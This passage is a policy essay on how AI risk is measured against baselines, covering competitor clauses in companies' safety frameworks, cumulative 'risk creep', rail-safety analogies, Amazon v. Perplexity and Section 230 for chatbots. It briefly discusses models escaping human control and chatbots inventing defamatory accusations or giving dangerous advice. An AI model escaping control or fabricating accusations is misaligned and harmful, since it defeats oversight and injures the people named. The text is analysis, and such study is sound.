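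*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, how often each tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose ten criminal groups each attempt two cyberattacks a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success. The expected damage is $1 million a year. If a model leads each group to make three attempts a year and raises their success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $2.4 million. A trial that measured only the success rate would find a 1.6-fold uplift and miss the extra attempts.

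### Baselines with and without AI

Hong and colleagues blocked language models for the internet-only group, which made the comparison clean. But search engines now often show AI summaries, so saying that a model helps a wrongdoer "no more than a search engine" could mean that it adds nothing to the search engines of 2023 or that it adds nothing to one that already contains a language model.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the combined risk of all the models becomes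 unacceptable.

Murray and colleagues use a pre-AI baseline, comparing attackers who have AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a post-AI baseline. The company released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. It rated the model's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

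Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on several biology benchmarks. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored highest, at 61%, but four other models came within one percentage point, so Beam adds very little compared with other open-weight models. Even the lowest of the 13 scored 48.3%, and a score of 31% is better than the median expert's. Novices using only the internet scored about 10% on an earlier version of the test. All 13 models therefore have far more of the relevant knowledge than a beginner with a search engine, which is the pre-AI baseline.

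The report acknowledges that benchmarks don't measure whether a model improves anyone's laboratory work. Even so, how a score looks depends largely on the baseline it is compared with.

One of the 12 models in the baseline for Beam was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released fifteen months earlier, in August 2025. It had gone through a similar comparison before its release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of biological troubleshooting, and rival open models performed comparably.

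### Clauses about competitors

A post-AI baseline can also affect how well a company protects its own model. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
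| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust security if other public models had similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A model was "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered help beyond current tools, including open-weight models |
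| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

The clauses differ in how much they allow. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. OpenAI set more conditions. It would have to confirm the situation rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Amazon did not mention lowering any safeguard in its clause.

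Companies had widened these provisions over time. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would consider loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. It adopted the broader clause in October 2024. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause.

Companies revise these documents often, so the October 2025 wording may not reflect their current policies. Google DeepMind removed one sentence about competitors after seven months but kept others. Meta has since published an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. Reflection AI still used competitors' models as its baseline when it rated Beam in November 2026.

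A company with such a clause relies partly on its competitors' judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for letting its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open models when deciding how to protect it from theft. It is less clear whether the company may use the comparison for other safeguards.

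### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the risk of a catastrophe up to 25% above the baseline, and each new model raises the risk 20% above the previous model's level. The table sets the original risk at 100.

| Release | Risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20%: passes | 20%: passes |
| 2 | 144 | 20%: passes | 44%: fails |
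| 3 | 173 | 20%: passes | 73%: fails |
| 4 | 207 | 20%: passes | 107%: fails |
| 5 | 249 | 20%: passes | 149%: fails |

If each model is 20% riskier than the last and is compared only with that model, every model passes, but after five releases the risk is about two and a half times the original (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). With a fixed baseline, the second model fails. Medical devices can get worse in a similar way when the FDA clears each one as equivalent to its predecessor.

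With a moving baseline, a company can also pass by taking smaller steps. If it went straight from the original baseline to the second model, it would raise the risk by 44% and fail. If it released the first model in between, it would pass both times, though the total increase would be the same. The releases could also come from different companies. Five companies that each release one model a year could release all the models in the table within a year, and each could truthfully say that it had added only 20%.

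Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster decline, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others follow. The Frontier Model Forum has itself warned of "risk creep".

The example assumes that risk rises steadily, but better vaccines or computer security could reduce it between releases. The percentages also don't show how large the risk is. If the original risk were one in a billion a year, multiplying it by two and a half would hardly matter, and if it were one in a hundred, even the first release might be unacceptable. An absolute limit solves this problem, but a fixed baseline doesn't. Murray and colleagues give the example of American aviation rules, which require that failures likely to bring down an aircraft happen less than once in a billion flight hours, regardless of how often a rival manufacturer's aircraft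 crash.

### Whether one company's restraint changes anything

The best defence of a post-AI baseline is that a decision should depend on what it would change. If anyone can download a model that answers a dangerous question, a second company achieves little by refusing to answer it. An attacker will use the first model, while a vaccine researcher who asks the second company's model for help gets a refusal. Strong safeguards also take time and money, so a careful company may lose customers to a less careful one without making anyone safer.

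This defence is sound if the two models are substitutes, but a company may struggle to tell whether they are, because it has to judge a rival's model and safeguards, often from incomplete public information. In May 2025 Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stronger protections, and applied them as a precaution. A competitor's model would presumably be harder for it to assess.

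For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold for total risk to stay the same:

- Attackers know about the less protected model. They may instead try a famous one, whose maker has just lowered its safeguards.
- They can switch to it easily. This is often true, but running a large open-weight model takes expensive computers and technical skill, while a company's chatbot needs only a web browser.
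- They gain nothing from using both models together. This is unlikely, because one model may be good at a step where the other is weak.

The defence is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more people to such advice, no matter how many people the first has already harmed.

Risks from models that escape human control can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The chances may well be correlated, because developers use similar methods. If the models share a flaw, the second adds less to the chance of a failure, but both might fail at once and do more damage. Correlation also gives a company less reason to be reassured when its model looks no worse than its rivals' models. If they all use the same tests and those tests miss a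 danger, no model will look worse than the others.

A company that considers how its rivals are likely to behave, as well as their current models, can also help cause that behaviour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how each company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow this process but not necessarily stop it, because a third company could then use OpenAI's weaker safeguards as its own baseline.

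The law does not always accept the argument that harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five owners liable.

### Open weights and later baselines

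The defence is strongest when the competitor's model has open weights, because nobody can take it away from attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once they are out. Users can remove an open model's safeguards and share the altered copy, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

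The same fact is a reason for more caution before releasing an open-weight model. If a company lowers the safeguards on a closed model because of a competitor, it can restore them when the competitor improves. It can't undo an open-weight release, even if its assessment of the competitor proves wrong, and the released model becomes part of the baseline for every later model. Tse and colleagues, who work for an AI safety group and a Chinese developer of open-weight models, conclude that extra precautions should begin at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

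### The rule in European rail safety

Other industries also compare new systems with old ones. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). As Williams and colleagues explain, it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

Under GAMAB, which is also a relative standard, a railway that installs new signals has to match the safety of the best existing systems, so safety should stay the same or improve with each replacement. A competitor clause, by contrast, lets a company move towards the safeguards of a less careful rival. GAMAB also has no allowance like the 25% in the example, so the first release in the table would fail.

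The rule is harder to apply to AI because railways have long accident records and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. New railway signals also usually replace old ones, so the old risk disappears. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of comparison for AI systems that take over an existing process. But a new general-purpose model seldom replaces the search engines and other models that an attacker could use. It adds one more, so total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than any of the others.

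Biological research is a closer parallel to the competitor clauses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, officials may consider the added risk of one more fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight, which limits the risk each one adds. An AI company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline may have no such assurance about the competitor.

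## Telling the sound parts of a comparison from the misleading ones

A company that measures its model's risk against a competitor's relies on a comparison, as ROSS and Clearview did, but often nobody outside the company has to accept the comparison. The table lists who judged the comparison in seven of the main cases and what happened.

| New practice | Accepted practice | Feature they are said to share | Condition that fails or is in doubt | Who decided | Outcome |
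|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training chatbots on books (US) | Search indexing, Google Books | Copying whole works to analyse them | The product takes little of the works' market | Two trial judges in California, 2025 | Training was fair use in both cases |
| Training ROSS's legal search engine | Google Books | Users never see the copied text | The tool leads people to the source and doesn't compete with it | Third Circuit, 2026 | Not fair use |
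| AI answers in Google Search (UK) | Search snippets | Material from web pages, with links | Owners can refuse without losing their place in search | Competition and Markets Authority, 2026 | Google must offer an opt-out |
| Training on song lyrics (Germany) | Text and data mining | Automated analysis to find patterns | The analysis doesn't interfere with sales of the works | Munich Regional Court, 2025 (under appeal) | Copies made to prepare data are lawful; lyrics kept in the model infringe |
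| Clearview's face search (Alberta) | Web search | Crawling public pages and returning links | The purpose is one a reasonable person would accept | Court of King's Bench, 2025 (under appeal) | Clearview must comply with the regulator's order |
| Software that detects breast cancer | Software that detects fractures | Marking suspicious areas on scans | The older device's record is evidence about the new one | FDA | Cleared for sale |
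| Releasing a model that knows biology | Web search | Supplying the same information | The user still has most of the work to do | The developers | Safeguards vary by company |

ROSS and the chatbot developers used the comparison as an argument, so the judges could reject it, as Judge Chhabria did when he refused to liken a model to a schoolchild. The Munich judges had less freedom because EU legislators had already permitted text and data mining, and the court had to decide how broadly to interpret that permission.

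The FDA's legal test for clearance is a comparison, so critics can object to how broadly the agency drew it, but not to its making one. Marginal risk is calculated by subtracting a baseline, so whoever chooses the baseline largely determines the result. In court, an opponent can attack a poor argument at the next hearing, but nobody has a right to challenge the baseline in a company's safety policy, so a poor one may last much longer.

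### Published tests for an analogy

Crootof and Ard ask lawyers to identify "legally salient characteristics," which are a good starting point because they tie a similarity to the purpose of a particular rule. One machine may need different comparisons under different rules. Lawyers can compare an autonomous weapon with other weapons when they ask how an army may use it. But child soldiers and animals used in combat are closer parallels for deciding who should answer for its mistakes, because both act independently and international criminal law holds neither responsible.

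A footnote in the article, drawn from Crootof's earlier work on these weapons, lists four ways an analogy can fail: it can overemphasize a trait, play one down, borrow a rule whose justification doesn't carry over, or be of no legal use. Clearview's comparison with Google overemphasized that its pictures were public. Comparing training to reading plays down the copying.

Crootof and Ard also quote a test by Nelson Tebbe and Robert Tsai for borrowing ideas between areas of constitutional law. The test covers how well the ideas fit together, how openly the borrower acknowledges the borrowing, "what is lifted and what is left behind", and what the borrowing achieves in practice. The third part is especially useful for examining lobbyists' arguments. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, borrowed the search rulings' permission to copy whole works but left out most of the conditions.

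Heather Whitney distinguishes two kinds of challenge to a comparison. An internal challenge questions whether the new practice resembles the old one, and an external challenge proposes a better comparison. In *Zhang v. Baidu*, the court likened a search engine to a newspaper because both select and arrange other people's information. Critics made an internal challenge when they answered that the two play different roles in society. An external challenge might have compared the search engine to a telephone directory instead.

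Maas argues in a review for the Institute for Law & AI that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for public debate, but a comparison that a company offers to a court usually includes factual claims, such as how much of a copied book users can see, and those can be false.

These tests all still require judgment. Crootof and Ard accept that people who read a rule's purpose differently will consider different traits important, but ask decision-makers to explain the choice, consider alternatives and re-examine the comparison as the technology changes.

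### Seven questions, in order

A decision-maker can combine these proposals with the lessons of the cases by asking:

1. What question did the earlier decision answer?
2. On what conditions did the earlier decision-maker accept the older practice?
3. Does each condition hold for the new practice, or does something else do the same job?
4. Does the new product replace the thing it draws on?
5. Do scale and reversibility differ?
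6. Is the baseline fixed, or does it move as new products appear?
7. Who has to prove the answers?

The first three questions turn Crootof and Ard's method into steps. The fourth comes from the search rulings, the sixth from research on marginal risk, and the seventh from Crootof and Ard's account of how a permissive default shifts the burden onto people who may be harmed. The fifth question and the way the questions are combined and ordered are synthesized from the cases and don't come from a published test.

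Asking the first question helps readers avoid treating permission under one law as permission under another. The rulings on thumbnails, for example, concerned copyright, so they were little help to Clearview in a privacy case.

To answer the second question, a decision-maker has to read the original ruling or statute rather than rely on a party's summary. The level of detail matters too. The Google Books judges recorded the size of each snippet and how much of a book Google blocked, so a developer that describes its own product only as "analysis" is comparing a detailed record with a single word. Describing both practices in the same detail also limits the problem that arose in *ROSS* and at FDA, where almost any two products looked alike if described broadly enough.

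A comparison can still hold when a condition is missing. Google won *Field* even though it displayed whole pages, and Judge Alsup accepted filters on Claude's output in place of limits on snippets. The decision-maker should ask why the condition mattered and whether something else serves the same purpose.

Replacing something counts against a product when the objection is about lost trade, but it can count in the product's favour when the objection is about safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineering principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk can be acceptable if risk elsewhere has fallen by at least as much. Like the European rail rule, this principle helps a product that replaces something riskier, which a new general-purpose model seldom does.

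A decision-maker can test whether a comparison holds at scale by asking, as the *Kelly* court did, what would happen if everyone did the same. For a model that writes novels, the answer may be the flood of competing books that worried Judge Chhabria. Reversibility is a separate issue, because a search engine can quickly remove a page from its results, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

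The sixth question applies only when a decision depends on a difference, as it does with FDA clearances and marginal risk. In both cases, small declines can add up.

The burden of proof comes last because it decides what the evidence leaves open. Suppose nobody knows whether AI-written thrillers reduce the sales of human-written ones. The developer wins if authors must prove harm, but loses on the same evidence if it must prove there is none. In American copyright suits the developer bears that burden, but in AI safety developers mostly apply their own standards. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

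Ordinary courts often work through such questions case by case without a list, and Dickinson would probably raise this as an objection to using one. The Third Circuit considered most of the questions in *ROSS*. The list is more useful in a public consultation or inside a company, where nobody is responsible for pointing out a missing condition.

### An AI agent as the user's browser

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a good test of the questions because the parties disagree about which older technology an AI agent resembles. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. If someone asks it to find a kettle on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

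Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge barred the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued.

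Perplexity argued on appeal that its agent acts no differently from a person using a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). It pointed to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon replied that Perplexity had itself described its Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a third analogy, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. A news story carried by Stockopedia quotes him as saying, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy."

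The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 without choosing between the comparisons. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers.

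The judges relied on how the product works. The user's browser requests each page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers receive only what the Assistant sends them. They found the clearest account of this in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined.

Two earlier cases gave only partial guidance. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. But the court mostly assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook and concentrated on whether it had permission. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a court declined to hold a company liable for its browser extension, which passively collected data already on users' computers. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but Perplexity's servers also had no direct contact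 with the website.

The first of the seven questions is the most useful here. The judges decided who enters Amazon's computers for the purposes of a law against hacking, and the comparison with a browser is sound on that point. They did not decide whether a shop has to serve AI agents, or who pays if an agent orders 40 kettles by mistake. They wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service.

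The comparison is weaker on other questions. An ordinary browser doesn't decide where to click, and it doesn't send its maker pictures of the customer's account to get instructions. Those differences matter for privacy and for responsibility when something goes wrong. Perplexity's servers also guide many shoppers' browsers, so one fault could cause mistakes in many accounts at once.

The Assistant doesn't replace Amazon, since the customer still buys from the store, but an agent may skip the advertisements and recommendations that a person would see. Amazon may have a genuine commercial grievance about this, but the CFAA is a poor law for dealing with it.

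Amazon wanted a ban before trial, so it had to show that it was likely to win. Its failure to do so doesn't prove that Perplexity acted lawfully, and the case continues. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon called the agent "uniquely reckless" when it asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

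Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by its own servers' activity. The ruling depended on Perplexity's servers having no direct contact with Amazon's, so evidence of such contact would remove the ruling's factual basis.

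That weekend Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents with food-delivery apps and online travel agencies, which, in Amazon's view, operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part. This comparison supports requiring agents to identify themselves, but it gives less support to letting Amazon block them. A delivery app is a separate business that offers a restaurant's food to the public, while the Assistant works inside the account of an existing Amazon customer.

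McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better law than the decision it replaced. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users, since Amazon might sue them if they are the ones accessing the site. Goldman also thinks a company could help its users so much that a court would treat the company as the one acting, but nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

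### A chatbot as a search engine under Section 230

Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that came from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Search engines are immune because other people write the pages they list.

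*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) shows how far that immunity extends. Colin O'Kroley sued Google because a search result showed his name beside words about indecency with a child. The words came from a different case, listed just before his in a collection of court decisions, and Google's snippet had run the two together. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that Google was immune because someone else had written the text and Google's software had only shortened it.

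A service can lose immunity by helping to create unlawful content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a flatmate-finding website was not immune for questions it wrote and required users to answer, including about their sex and sexual orientation. It remained immune for what users wrote in an open comments box.

At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and that Section 230 would not protect it. The Court then decided the case without ruling on that law.

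Whether a chatbot acts like a search engine probably depends on the sentence it writes. Suppose a newspaper's website reports that a jury acquitted a man of fraud. If a chatbot quotes the report and links to it, it acts much like a search engine. If it writes that the man committed fraud, the false statement appears on no web page, and it is hard to name anyone but the chatbot's developer who helped create it. A question such as "who is this man?" contains no accusation, which weakens any argument by the developer that the user supplied the content by asking.

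The comparison with search is weakest when a chatbot invents an accusation, which is also where the harm is clearest. Even though search engines are immune, a person defamed by a web page can still sue its author. An invented accusation has no such author, so extending immunity to the chatbot's developer would remove the only likely defendant.

Companies have been slow to make this comparison in court. Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, relied mainly on the First Amendment when it was sued over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The same month, OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law against a radio host who claimed ChatGPT had falsely linked him to embezzlement. But in November 2025, OpenAI included Section 230 among its defences in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine,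 a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

Developers may hesitate to plead Section 230 partly because the defence is hard to reconcile with the industry's position on copyright. It requires them to argue that the words came from someone else, but in the copyright cases they argue that their models write something new.

### Remedies and their costs

Judges usually have to work with existing law, but they can limit a ruling to the facts of the case, as they did in Google Books and *Perplexity*. Legislators and regulators have more options. Any of these remedies can block harmless uses if applied carelessly.

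One way to tell them apart is to split a practice into stages. Judge Alsup approved training and the scanning of purchased books without excusing Anthropic's pirated library, and Wikimedia wants courts to treat training and AI answers separately. But a condition attached to one stage can disappear from the decision on another. If a court approves training alone, authors who want limits on output like those on Google's snippets have to ask for them in a later case, which they may not be able to afford. Splitting can also lead a court to condemn harmless work. A medical researcher who copies 50,000 articles to count words has made 50,000 complete copies, and a judge who looked only at that stage would miss the reason for making them.

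Conditional permission lets a useful practice continue while giving some protection to the people it affects. Britain's rule for Google and the EU's exception for commercial text mining both depend on an opt-out. But a publisher that uses a general notice to keep its articles out of AI training may also shut out a company that only wants to count reports of a drug's side effects.

Conditions can be hardest on small firms. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that requires social-media platforms to verify their users' ages. Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Britain's regulator avoided this problem by imposing its rule on Google alone, but so the rule doesn't cover Google's smaller competitors.

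A fixed baseline prevents a series of small increases from passing unnoticed. It has to come with a limit that includes a safety margin, because the measurements are uncertain. If a rule allows a model to raise a risk by 25 percentage points, and the developer's estimate could be 10 points too low, a cautious developer would stop at a measured increase of 15 points. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave out such margins, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them.

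The margin will block some models whose true increase was below 25 points. A fixed baseline also becomes less informative with age. If everyone can already get dangerous information from an older open-weight model, a regulator that compares each new model with the search engines of 2023 may block a model that adds almost nothing, and deny it to vaccine researchers. An agency can reduce this problem by reporting the increase over both the old baseline and the current one, and by stating publicly when it changes the limit and why.

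Expiry dates, which Lee and colleagues suggested for medical AI, deal with comparisons that were once reasonable but no longer are. They also put Crootof and Ard's advice about re-examining analogies into practice, because someone has to look again by a set date.

But a small manufacturer might be unable to pay for the study it needs to renew a clearance, and patients would then lose a device that worked. Agencies may also struggle with the extra work. Dickinson says American agencies increasingly avoid rule-making because it has become so slow and legally risky. An agency in that position might renew every permission automatically, making the expiry date a formality.

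Direct evidence is the best remedy when researchers can collect it, as they did in the Swedish screening trial and the biology trials with novices. But such trials are slow, and a regulator that required them for every product would delay harmless products as long as dangerous ones.

The amount of evidence required before release should depend partly on whether anyone can undo a mistake. The FDA can withdraw a device, so provisional clearance followed by a study is often a reasonable risk. That approach doesn't work for open weights, because evidence that arrives after release comes too late to stop anyone from using the model. Experiments also can't directly measure how often rare catastrophes happen. They can at most test the separate steps that would lead to one, and someone still has to estimate how those steps combine.
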